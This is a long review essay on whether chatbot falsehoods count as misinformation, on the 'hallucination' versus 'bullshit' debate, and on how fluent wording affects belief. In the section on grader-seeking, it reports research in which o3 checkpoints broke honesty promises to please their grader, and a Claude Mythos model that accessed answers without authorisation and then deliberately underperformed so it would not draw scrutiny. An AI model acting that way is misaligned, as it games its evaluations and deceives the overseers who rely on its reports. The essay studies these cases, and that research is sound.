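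Other studies mostly found similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments in the US, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people without any outside help, and about as much as people who used Google. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to official voter guides. These voters answered in-depth questions better than those who used an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), an experiment in India, Singapore and the US, chatbot use improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. However, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* found that chatbot-guided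 search can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

The evidence so far suggests that looking something up with a chatbot usually leaves people better informed than not looking it up, and about as well informed as using a search engine. That is a good reason not to call chatbots as a whole a source of misinformation, but it does not settle how to classify their false answers. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, the correct answers it gave other patients do not help that patient.

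### Whether false output can be both

False output can be both a product fault and misinformation, unless misinformation requires a motive. If it doesn't, "product fault" describes where a falsehood came from and "misinformation" describes what it is or does to readers. Similarly, when a water company pumps contaminated water into people's homes, its engineers look for the broken filter while doctors look for people who are ill, and they don't first have to agree on whether it is an engineering problem or a health problem.

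The two labels can still compete for money and attention. A government that treats false output mainly as misinformation may fund media literacy lessons and leave developers with little reason to improve their models. One that treats it only as a product fault may accept a falling error rate without checking which false answers people believed. The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose for providers avoids some of this conflict, because it would make developers responsible for careless speech while still judging an answer partly by how an average user would understand it.

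## The case that the word "hallucination" misinforms people

Critics also say that calling false output "hallucination" misinforms the public and policymakers about how language models work. Computer scientists first used the word for other programs, which it described better than it describes chatbots.

### From translation software to chatbots

In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu trace the word to 1980s papers on language processing and image enhancement. It reached a wider public in 2015, when journalists used it for the psychedelic pictures that Google's DeepDream program produced. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) points out that researchers in computer vision gave it several meanings, some contradictory.

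The use of "hallucination" for language models began with machine translation, where researchers noticed that software sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the text it was translating. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term for this failure to Lee and colleagues, who studied how small changes to a sentence could trigger it. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied the word to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. By this definition, if a program summarises a news story about a flood in Lyon and adds that Lyon is in France, which the story never mentions, the addition is a hallucination.

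The word therefore described a failure to stick to a document, whether or not the result was false. The metaphor made some sense there, because the program was given a text and described something else. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adds that a person who hallucinates has an unreal perception that feels real, and unfaithful text likewise seems to rest on a real source and is hard to spot at first glance. This likeness is more about how the text strikes a reader than about what happens in the machine.

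After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, news headlines and warning labels on AI websites applied "hallucination" to a program that often had no source document to follow, and the word came to mean a confident false answer. Some doctors disliked this, and *AI Hallucinations* cites an article in the psychiatric journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that called the term a misnomer. Bergstrom and Ogbunu proposed "bullshit" instead, in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous.

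### Frankfurt's concept and its use for ChatGPT

In the essay *On Bullshit* (1986), Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it and says whatever serves his purpose, which may happen to be true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the people make this town the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether they do. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that a bullshitter conceals how little he cares whether his statements are true. Frankfurt thought bullshitting more dangerous than lying, because a liar at least recognises that the truth matters.

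Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They noticed that Frankfurt mostly defines bullshit by a lack of concern for truth, but in places also requires the speaker to deceive people about what he is doing. They therefore distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. A student who bluffs through an essay to look well read produces hard bullshit, while someone who talks for the sake of talking produces the soft kind.

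Their main argument is meant to work whether or not ChatGPT has a mind:

1. Anything a speaker says with indifference to its truth is bullshit.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
4. If it has intentions, they reflect its design, which aims at text that reads like a person's. True sentences are often likely ones, so ChatGPT may be right much of the time, but it still does not intend to be.
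5. Either way ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, so what it produces is at least soft bullshit.

It follows that ChatGPT's true answers are bullshit too. *Humility and hallucinations* (2026) accepts this and describes language models as always making things up, although most of what they make up happens to be true. "Bullshit" therefore cannot simply replace "hallucination", because it covers everything a chatbot produces, and an engineer who wants to know how often the chatbot is wrong needs a word for the false answers alone.

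Hicks and colleagues are less sure that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, but they suggest two possible sources for the intention to mislead that this would require. One is a person, such as a student who hands in a ChatGPT essay and wants the marker to think an attentive human wrote it. The other is the program's function. Training shaped ChatGPT somewhat as breeding shapes an animal, and some philosophers believe that such selection gives a thing goals. ChatGPT's goal would be to pass for a normal conversation partner with beliefs of its own. This second suggestion is hard to reconcile with chatbots readily identifying themselves as AI programs.

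### Whether a program without a mind can be indifferent

Most of the replies attack the claim that a program with no intentions is therefore indifferent to truth. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, thinks critics adopted the word "bullshit" too quickly, because models lack the aims that Frankfurt attributes to bullshitters. *Output first*, by Wyatt, summarises a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who add that a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't. It is far from clear whether a language model could ever care, so the comparison may treat the machine as more human than it is.

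Fisher takes the objection further. Indifference may be an attitude, which a mindless program cannot have. Even if bullshitting requires only a lack of concern, a bullshitter still has to say something, and saying something normally requires an intention. For example, wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet.

Hicks and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They admit that a rock cannot care about truth either and that nobody would call it a bullshitter. Their answer is that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and is designed to make them convincing. But a thermometer that reads the temperature aloud also produces meaningful sentences, and it has no intentions, so it does not intend to convey truths. It would still be absurd to call "It is 20 degrees" bullshit. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the thermometer's makers built it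 to be accurate. That is a good reply, but it means that the lack of intentions was never what made ChatGPT's output bullshit. The whole argument then depends on the claim that ChatGPT is designed to produce convincing text and not to be accurate.

Fisher offers a definition that does not refer to minds, under which a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. The important question is then whether the system includes any checking procedure. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It described a countryside visit in the summer of 1992, a misstep, delighted photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later the same request produced a reply that no such incident was on record. Fisher notes that other users could still get false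 accounts, so the change does not prove that a checking system had been added, but it illustrates the difference that one could make.

Under Fisher's definition, a system would no longer be bullshitting if it checked a finished answer against published sources, or passed a calculation to other software and reported the result. This would hold even if the sources were poor and the answer false, just as a person who sincerely repeats a bad newspaper story is not a bullshitter. The test is so easy to pass that Google's nonsensical summary about microscopic bees might not count as bullshit, because it drew on a document the system had retrieved. Fisher's definition identifies one bad way of producing answers, but a reader deciding whether to believe an answer also needs to know how good the checks are.

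Routledge (2025) raises another objection, about motive, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*. Routledge argues that Frankfurt condemned bullshit because the speaker pursues some other goal at the truth's expense, and sees no such goal in a chatbot. Indifference to truth is not enough, since an actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true and isn't bullshitting anyone. Bergstrom and Ogbunu had already suggested that the motive could be the makers' own. On their view, a program bullshits when its creators design it to impress people without taking care that its output is true. The question then concerns the company's conduct rather than the program's mind, and companies differ in how much care they take.

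### Whether the design ignores truth

The other half of the argument by cases concerns what language models are built to do. Routledge compares a chatbot to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find north because the field and the direction are closely aligned. In the same way, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and*" also makes the sentence true. Gunkel and Coghlan also think it is misleading to call models wholly indifferent to truth when developers have tuned them for correctness, because such models appear to track the truth.

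Hicks and colleagues have an answer to the Shakespeare example, which is that human bullshitters are often right too. A salesman may mention a car's real virtues because they help to sell it. The important cases are those where the truth differs from a convincing answer. The birthdays that pretrained models invent suggest that in such cases the models go on producing what is likely. The compass has the same limitation, since it leads a walker astray wherever magnetic north differs much from true north.

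The case is weaker for models that have been trained further, and the philosophers' own account of function helps show why. If selecting for human-like text gives a program the goal of sounding human, then selecting for correct answers should give it the goal of being correct. In 2024 the philosophers could reasonably treat selection for human-like text as the main kind. Developers have since put far more effort into selecting for correct answers, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them.

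Gunkel and Coghlan would avoid the problem by judging what a model produces rather than its inner workings. Wyatt develops this into a definition, on which an assertion that someone or something offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does nothing to further the aims of that inquiry. By this definition, a ChatGPT list of five nonexistent articles on theories of truth is bullshit, but a Claude report that finds real flaws in a draft paper is not.

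This version has the advantage of allowing that some answers are good. But bullshit in this sense still isn't the same as false output, because a true statement can be useless. Wyatt describes a restaurant in Nice that calls sardines in oil "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". A chatbot that pads an answer with grand phrases could likewise be bullshitting without making an error. The definition also leaves out Frankfurt's main idea, that bullshit comes from a certain attitude to truth. It resembles the argument for calling false output misinformation because of its effect on readers, since both concern what the text does for a person who wants to know something.

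### Evidence on indifference to truth

In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) try to measure bullshit through the statistics of chatbot prose. Style is weak evidence of indifference to truth, though, because careful and careless scholars alike can write pompously or plainly.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index", which compares what a model asserts with how likely it takes the statement to be. If r is the correlation between the two, the index is

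BI = 1 − |r|.

A model that asserts what it rates as probable and denies what it rates as improbable has a correlation near 1 and an index near 0. If its assertions are unrelated to its own estimates, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. The vertical bars mean that the sign of r is ignored, so a model that reliably asserted the opposite of what it rated as probable would also have an index near 0. This fits Frankfurt's view, because such a model would be a liar, and a liar takes the truth into account.

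*Machine Bullshit* finds that further training on human ratings raises the index. Hicks and colleagues can take this as support, since the training that makes chatbots pleasant to use also weakens the link between what they estimate to be true and what they assert. But the finding conflicts with their claim that every language model is indifferent to truth by design, because training would then have little link to weaken. The result suggests that indifference comes in degrees and that developers' choices affect it.

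The index does not measure whether the model's estimates are right, so a low index would not be a reason to believe what a chatbot says. A model that confidently rates a false statement as true, and asserts it, gets a perfect score. Such an error is closer to an honest mistake than to bullshit, as far as those words apply to a program.

In one experiment, GPT-5 declined to answer whenever its two answers to a question disagreed. Judging by the scores that Kalai and colleagues published, this safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, removing about 30 wrong answers for every seven right ones. If the model's behaviour had contained no information about what was true, the safeguard would have removed right and wrong answers in roughly equal proportion. This suggests that the information was available but the model did not use it when it answered only once.

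The same gap between having information and using it limits what researchers can learn by looking inside a model. They can train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. If the classifier works on new statements, the model contains a signal that correlates with truth, but that signal may not influence what the model writes.

Developers can create that influence by training models on answers that a program can check. Language models now write mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program checks them line by line. It rejects any proof with a missing step, so a model cannot succeed by sounding convincing. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the checker ensures that the result is true and the model only supplies candidate proofs. That is a fair description of a system that tries proofs until one passes. It fits less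 well once developers have used the checker's results to train the model, because the model then produces correct proofs more often than before, including on problems it has not seen.

However, a model may learn to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) instead of getting things right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved during training, which had been trained for ability but not for safety. Observing the model's behaviour would not have been enough, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave alike as long as the grader and the developers favour the same thing.

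To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
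|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it judged the grader would reward, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. This fits Frankfurt's account in a way not anticipated in the 2024 argument. A bullshitter says what serves some purpose other than the truth, and here the purpose was a high score. The result also counts against Routledge's view that chatbots have no motive that threatens the truth, if "motive" can include a learned tendency to seek approval.

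Some behaviour of this kind is closer to lying, because the model is not indifferent to which answer is correct. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These results come from unreleased versions of o3 and measure promise-breaking in a coding task, not false answers to factual questions. The invented documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, so the differences are more informative than the individual percentages.

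How well "indifferent to truth" describes a language model depends heavily on how its answers were graded during training. If a proof checker does the grading, a model trained to win approval also learns to produce correct proofs. If the grader is a person who checks nothing, the model scores better by producing answers that look right. The description is therefore fairly good for questions that nobody checked during training, but poor for questions where training rewarded only correct answers. This narrows the Glasgow philosophers' claim, but it still covers a great deal of everyday use, because most of what people ask chatbots is of the unchecked kind.

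### What "hallucination" gets wrong

Someone could reject the term "bullshit" and still agree that "hallucination" is a poor term. Hicks and colleagues make two complaints about it. The first is that hallucinating is a failure of perception, and language models do not perceive. In a popular version of their argument, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they use the example of Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyesight fails when he sees a dagger that isn't there.

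This is correct but may not matter much. People say that a computer has a virus without believing that it has a biological infection. A metaphor misleads only if people draw false conclusions from it, and the philosophers did not test whether readers do. Their own word, "bullshit", has a similar problem. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) call "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" mental metaphors, since each describes a machine in terms normally used for people. "Bullshitter" arguably suggests more of a mind than "hallucination" does, because bullshitting is something a person does, while a hallucination happens to a person.

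The other complaint is that "hallucination" suggests a malfunction, although a language model produces a false reference by the same process as a true one. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* likewise objects that the word implies errors are defects in a system that usually works, when the system is behaving as designed. Bergstrom and Ogbunu raise this objection to both "hallucination" and "confabulation", because both words refer to a malfunction in medicine.

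This complaint is more important because it concerns what people should expect. Someone who thinks of false output as an occasional breakdown might look for signs of trouble, such as garbled sentences, and trust an answer without them, even if it contains an invented reference.

But "as designed" can mean either that a program runs as its code specifies or that it does what it is supposed to do. A bridge obeys the same laws of physics when it collapses as when it stands, but engineers still call the collapse a failure because the bridge was supposed to carry traffic. Similarly, a company that sells a chatbot for answering questions can fail its customers even if the code runs correctly. The complaint is right about the mechanism, but it does not show that false output is acceptable in the product. Hicks and colleagues also acknowledge that only some philosophers regard human hallucinations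 as a deviation from the usual process of perception, so the contrast with humans is less secure than the Macbeth example suggests.

### The harms the critics predict

Hicks and colleagues expect the word to do harm in five ways:

- It encourages hype, because a machine that can hallucinate sounds like a machine with a mind.
- It may cause needless alarm among the public.
- It points engineers towards the wrong repairs.
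- It shifts blame from the people who make and use chatbots to the chatbots themselves.
- It encourages misplaced trust in correct answers, as if the machine had seen the facts properly on those occasions.

They support these predictions by reasoning about what the word implies and present no experiment on readers. Hype and alarm could both occur, since a word that suggests a mind may excite investors and frighten other people, but evidence of either one would then seem to confirm the theory. The point about blame is plausible in cases like that of the American lawyer whose 2023 brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Naming the person responsible would make this clearer than changing the word, because "the chatbot hallucinated" and "the chatbot bullshitted" both leave out that the lawyer did not check, and the second sounds even more like an accusation against the machine.

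The philosophers are right that an answer can be true without the system having checked it, so good answers on one subject don't guarantee good answers on another. But a reader who took "it's all bullshit" literally would also reject many good answers. In the trials that compared chatbots with search engines, people learned about as much from each, which would be surprising if people were right to disbelieve chatbots.

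Later events have tested the prediction about repairs best. Hicks and colleagues reasoned that if a chatbot misperceived the world, the natural remedy would be to connect it to real sources. They thought attempts to do this had largely failed, and took that as a sign that the metaphor was wrong. Their evidence was reasonable at the time. In one early test, ChatGPT supplied five references for its claims about biology, and none of the titles existed. Connecting it to Wolfram Alpha, a program for mathematics and factual data, improved its performance on simple problems only moderately.

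The claim that search and databases don't work very well is outdated, because retrieval reduces false output, though it doesn't eliminate it. Whether a fix works is weak evidence of whether a word is apt, although by the philosophers' own reasoning the improvement from giving the machine real sources should count slightly in favour of the metaphor. Retrieval helps a program that predicts text because the right answer becomes much more likely when it is already in the input, and this explanation needs no theory of machine perception.

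They also doubted the value of training models to reason step by step, which they considered expensive and unlikely to solve the problem completely. Developers adopted it despite the cost, and it has become a standard way to improve models in mathematics and programming. However, models trained this way, such as o4-mini, still give false answers, as they expected. Their 2024 warning that a database makes a true answer more likely but does not guarantee it also still holds.

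Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the critique behind the new term has implausible implications, is incoherent in its broader aims and is counterproductive in education. Hicks, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*, hopes that the term might dissuade students from using an untrustworthy technology. But in a survey that Routledge cites, 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment in 2025, up from 53% a year before. If nearly all students use generative AI, a term that implies every answer is worthless encourages universities to ban it or to design assessments around it. Routledge expects bans to fail because detection is unreliable, and would rather teach students how the systems work and how to question their output.

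Routledge would keep some critical vocabulary but aim it at particular faults, with "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations and "botlicking" for flattery. These words at least distinguish between kinds of bad answer. The claim that "bullshit" has made education policy worse is harder to support, because universities worried about cheating long before the paper appeared and would have considered bans without it. Both sides assume that changing the word changes what people do with chatbots. Analysing the words cannot settle whether "hallucination" misleads the public or "bullshit" misleads universities.

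## Whether fluent wording makes people believe false answers

The argument for treating false output as misinformation includes the claim that fluent, assured wording makes readers more likely to believe what they read, even when it is false. Researchers have tested this claim by measuring different things. Some asked people how credible a chatbot seemed, some asked how likely a particular answer was to be true, and a few looked at what people did with the answer. These measures can give different results, because someone might find a chatbot impressive and still doubt its claim that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy, or half believe the claim and have the chemotherapy anyway.

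### Why an easy sentence can seem true

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes something in. It describes the reader's experience, although smooth text usually increases it. People judge a statement slightly truer when its colour stands out from the page, and a saying truer when it rhymes, though neither colour nor rhyme affects whether it is true. The usual explanation is that readers mistake ease for familiarity, because familiar things are easy to take in. On this account, the statement then feels right because statements that people have met many times are more often true than newly invented ones. The same mechanism may explain why people judge repeated statements truer than new ones.

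Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, counts this "truth effect" among the reasons why language models can seem designed to deceive. The idea is reasonable, but the effect could be weaker with chatbots than in the laboratory. In experiments on processing fluency, the same person often sees both easy-to-read and hard-to-read statements. A chatbot writes nearly everything equally well, so its readers don't get this contrast. Newspapers and encyclopedias are well written too, so a chatbot's answers may be only a little easier to read than they are, and much easier only than something like a muddled forum post.

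Fluency should also raise belief in true answers, so whether it does net harm depends partly on how many answers are true. Suppose that fluent wording raises the share of a chatbot's answers that readers believe by ten percentage points, for true and false answers alike. If 950 of 1,000 answers are true, readers gain 95 true beliefs and five false ones. They are better informed overall, though no better at telling true answers from false ones. The same increase would do net harm on a subject where most of the answers were wrong. An experiment that shows people only false answers therefore can't establish whether a style makes them more likely to believe false answers in particular or all answers.

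### Why the usual checks on a source fail

Readers have other ways to judge a source. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus argues that none of five methods people use to judge online claims works well on a chatbot. The argument is about whether people have good reason to believe chatbots, not whether they do.

One of the five checks is whether a text sounds like the work of an expert. This works fairly well for text written by people, because someone who learns the vocabulary of high-energy physics usually learns some physics too. A language model learns to reproduce the vocabulary whether or not it gets the physics right. Expert style in its output is therefore no longer a sign of expert knowledge, and readers who have always relied on that sign have no obvious reason to notice.

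People also ask whether a source has authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any, because it has a model of what people write and no independent model of the world. If it learned chess from everything people have written about chess, it might answer a request for a move with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer, the former world champion. A known counterexample is a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which researchers found had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also covers the history of the game and Shakespeare's *Othello*, all of which could influence its move. This explains why a chatbot might play Othello worse than a specialised program, but a source can have some authority without being the best available. The claim about authority is the weakest part of the argument. It resembles the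 claim that chatbots are indifferent to truth by design, which no longer fits subjects where developers train models on answers that a program can check.

The case is stronger for two other checks: whether a claim is plausible in itself, and whether the source is right about things the reader already knows. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. ChatGPT replied that it had no information when he asked this first, but it wrote several paragraphs when he asked after questions about a related and much-discussed argument. In one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader could reject that answer because Popper and Lewis don't match the names in the thesis, so checking plausibility does help to weed out absurdities. Other answers got the names right but the thesis wrong,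 and a newcomer could not have spotted that error.

Someone who knew the related argument and tested ChatGPT on it would have been misled, because its answers on that argument could be quite good. It would be an odd coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But a chatbot's reliability can drop sharply between neighbouring topics, so a good answer on one is little evidence that its answer on the next will be good.

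Finally, a reader can compare several sources. Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, seems more useful than Magnus allows, at least when errors vary from one answer to the next. He thinks it is little better than asking once. But when Kalai and colleagues discarded the answers that GPT-5 changed on a second try, they removed far more wrong answers than right ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, although such people may simply be more careful. Asking the question again is different from asking a chatbot to confirm its answer. When a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research asked it whether the cases it had cited were real, it replied that it had checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of doing.

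Magnus took the examples from a 2023 version of ChatGPT and does not claim to prove that nobody can trust a chatbot. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which readers can open and evaluate with all the old checks. Readers who stay in the chat window have to judge the answer mainly by its wording.

### Ratings of the chatbot

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect answers as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

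Accuracy may still have affected the ratings. If an eloquent, inaccurate chatbot and a curt, accurate one are rated about the same, then fluency and accuracy would each raise a curt, inaccurate chatbot's rating by about the same amount. The finding fits users who noticed the errors and lowered the chatbot's rating for them, but raised it by about as much for the prose. People who know nothing about a subject can't notice the errors, so accuracy would add almost nothing to their ratings and fluency would probably count for more.

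A high rating for a chatbot doesn't show that people believe its answers. For example, a fan of *The Lord of the Rings* may rate a chatbot highly for an elegant paragraph that calls Gimli an elf, while still knowing that he is a dwarf.

McVerry describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a set, received an answer containing false information and rated how credible it was. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was. People who got the more conversational version found the false information more credible, even when it was as far-fetched as the claim about ginger and chemotherapy.

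The researchers explain this with what they call the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A chatty manner seems to suppress that assumption. If they are right, the result depends more on how human the chatbot seems than on how easy its sentences are to read. The university's account gives no effect sizes, so the difference could be small. And since everyone received false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style would make true answers more credible by the same amount.

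Confident wording may have a similar effect, though the evidence comes from a very small study. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark in which 24 people asked a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot answered either confidently or hesitantly, and called itself either "I" or "the system". When it sounded confident, people found its answers easier to believe and were more likely to choose it as their main source. But some reacted the other way, and one lost trust "immediately" when the chatbot was too assertive. Many also checked Google's top result and often trusted it more than the chatbot, even when the two agreed.

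Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that people are especially inclined to trust chatbots. In one, 1,059 people read about nanoparticles in sunscreen, with either a scientist or a chatbot as the source. They rated the scientist more trustworthy and the scientist's information more credible. In another, readers found text from a language model clearer and more engaging but rated it no higher for competence or trustworthiness. This result fits poorly with the simplest account of fluency, in which clearer text also seems more reliable.

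The findings are compatible because they address different questions. The sunscreen experiment compared a chatbot with a scientist, and people could prefer the scientist while still trusting a fluent chatbot more than a clumsy one. People who ask a chatbot about sunscreen at home usually don't have a scientist's answer to compare with it. Still, nothing in these results suggests that fluent wording outweighs everything else, and how the source is labeled clearly matters.

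### How sure readers are of an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's beliefs more precisely than chatbot ratings do. They showed 301 people answers from language models, with explanations, and asked how probable it was that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with how often the answers were right and with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

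Their measure of calibration sorts all the estimates into bins, such as those between 80% and 90%. If bin m contains n of the N estimates, with average confidence conf and a share acc of right answers, the calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |conf − acc|,

added up over all the bins. For example, suppose a reader gives 50 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right. The reader gives another 50 answers a 60% chance, and half of those are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the model's own confidence has an error of 0.08 on the same answers, the *calibration gap* between reader and model is 0.12.

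Steyvers and colleagues found such a gap for all three models they tested. When people misjudged the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated it. This may be partly because the team chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, and the two models tested on multiple-choice questions were right only 55% and 50% of the time. A participant with a fair idea of how well chatbots answer ordinary questions could have looked overconfident on these.

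The choice of questions matters less for the team's other measure, AUC, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half in the usual definition. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
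|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong. The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about this, but the explanations conveyed almost none of it. The models tested are old. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge and had little besides the text to go on, as do many people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know.

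In a further experiment, the team varied how much doubt the explanations expressed and how long they were. Readers were less confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more doubt. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third kind gave no reasons and had about nine. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when no reasons were given. The extra words did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

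Processing fluency is a poor explanation for the effect of length on belief, because 115 words take more effort to read than nine. More likely, readers take length as a sign that there are good reasons for the answer. People who worry about "fluent" chatbots tend to treat length and ease of reading as the same thing, but they call for different remedies. Shorter answers would reduce the effect of length, but plainer prose would not.

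Some experiments on explanations found smaller effects or none. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) gave people various kinds of help in judging whether claims were true. People who judged wrongly with help were still fairly confident, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But explanations from a language model alone led to lower confidence than retrieved passages did, whether people judged rightly or wrongly. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The subject mattered more, since confidence matched accuracy better on one of the study's two datasets than on the other.

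A null result of this kind suggests that rewording an explanation has less effect than public discussion of fluent language models implies. It doesn't rule out an effect of style on belief, because a persuasive explanation could raise people's confidence equally in all their judgements and leave the link between confidence and accuracy unchanged.

People do not necessarily judge answers better when evaluating them is their job. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators scored answers from several chatbots over three rounds. They often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance, and as the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-formed errors pass. The study can't show how much fluency contributed, because the researchers changed the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, and the evaluators may have been tired.

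### When a chatbot argues for a falsehood

A chatbot can argue as fluently for a false conclusion as for a true one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether truth has a persuasive advantage in conversation. Thomas Costello had also led the 2024 experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories. For the new study, the team ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. The researchers then instructed a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again.

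The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards, but the researchers told the models they could invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

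| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbots increased belief about as effectively as they reduced it, except where the researchers demanded accuracy. The table omits GPT-5.2, the fourth newer model, because it mostly did not follow its instructions. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

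The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while the honest one persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

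People did not seem to hold the deception against the chatbot. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading version's arguments as stronger (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale) and said it gave them more new information. However, when the team pooled all the conversations in which a chatbot had followed its instructions, the version arguing against the theories was rated higher. These mixed results suggest that people's ratings of a chatbot are a poor guide to whether it is telling the truth.

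None of the four experiments varied fluency, so they can't show that fluent wording persuaded people. The researchers attribute the persuasion to the large number of apparent facts. In the first three experiments, the chatbots made about 35 claims per conversation, more than people can practically check while chatting. If the researchers are right, chatbots persuade because their text looks like evidence, and there is no reason to expect clumsier prose to protect anyone.

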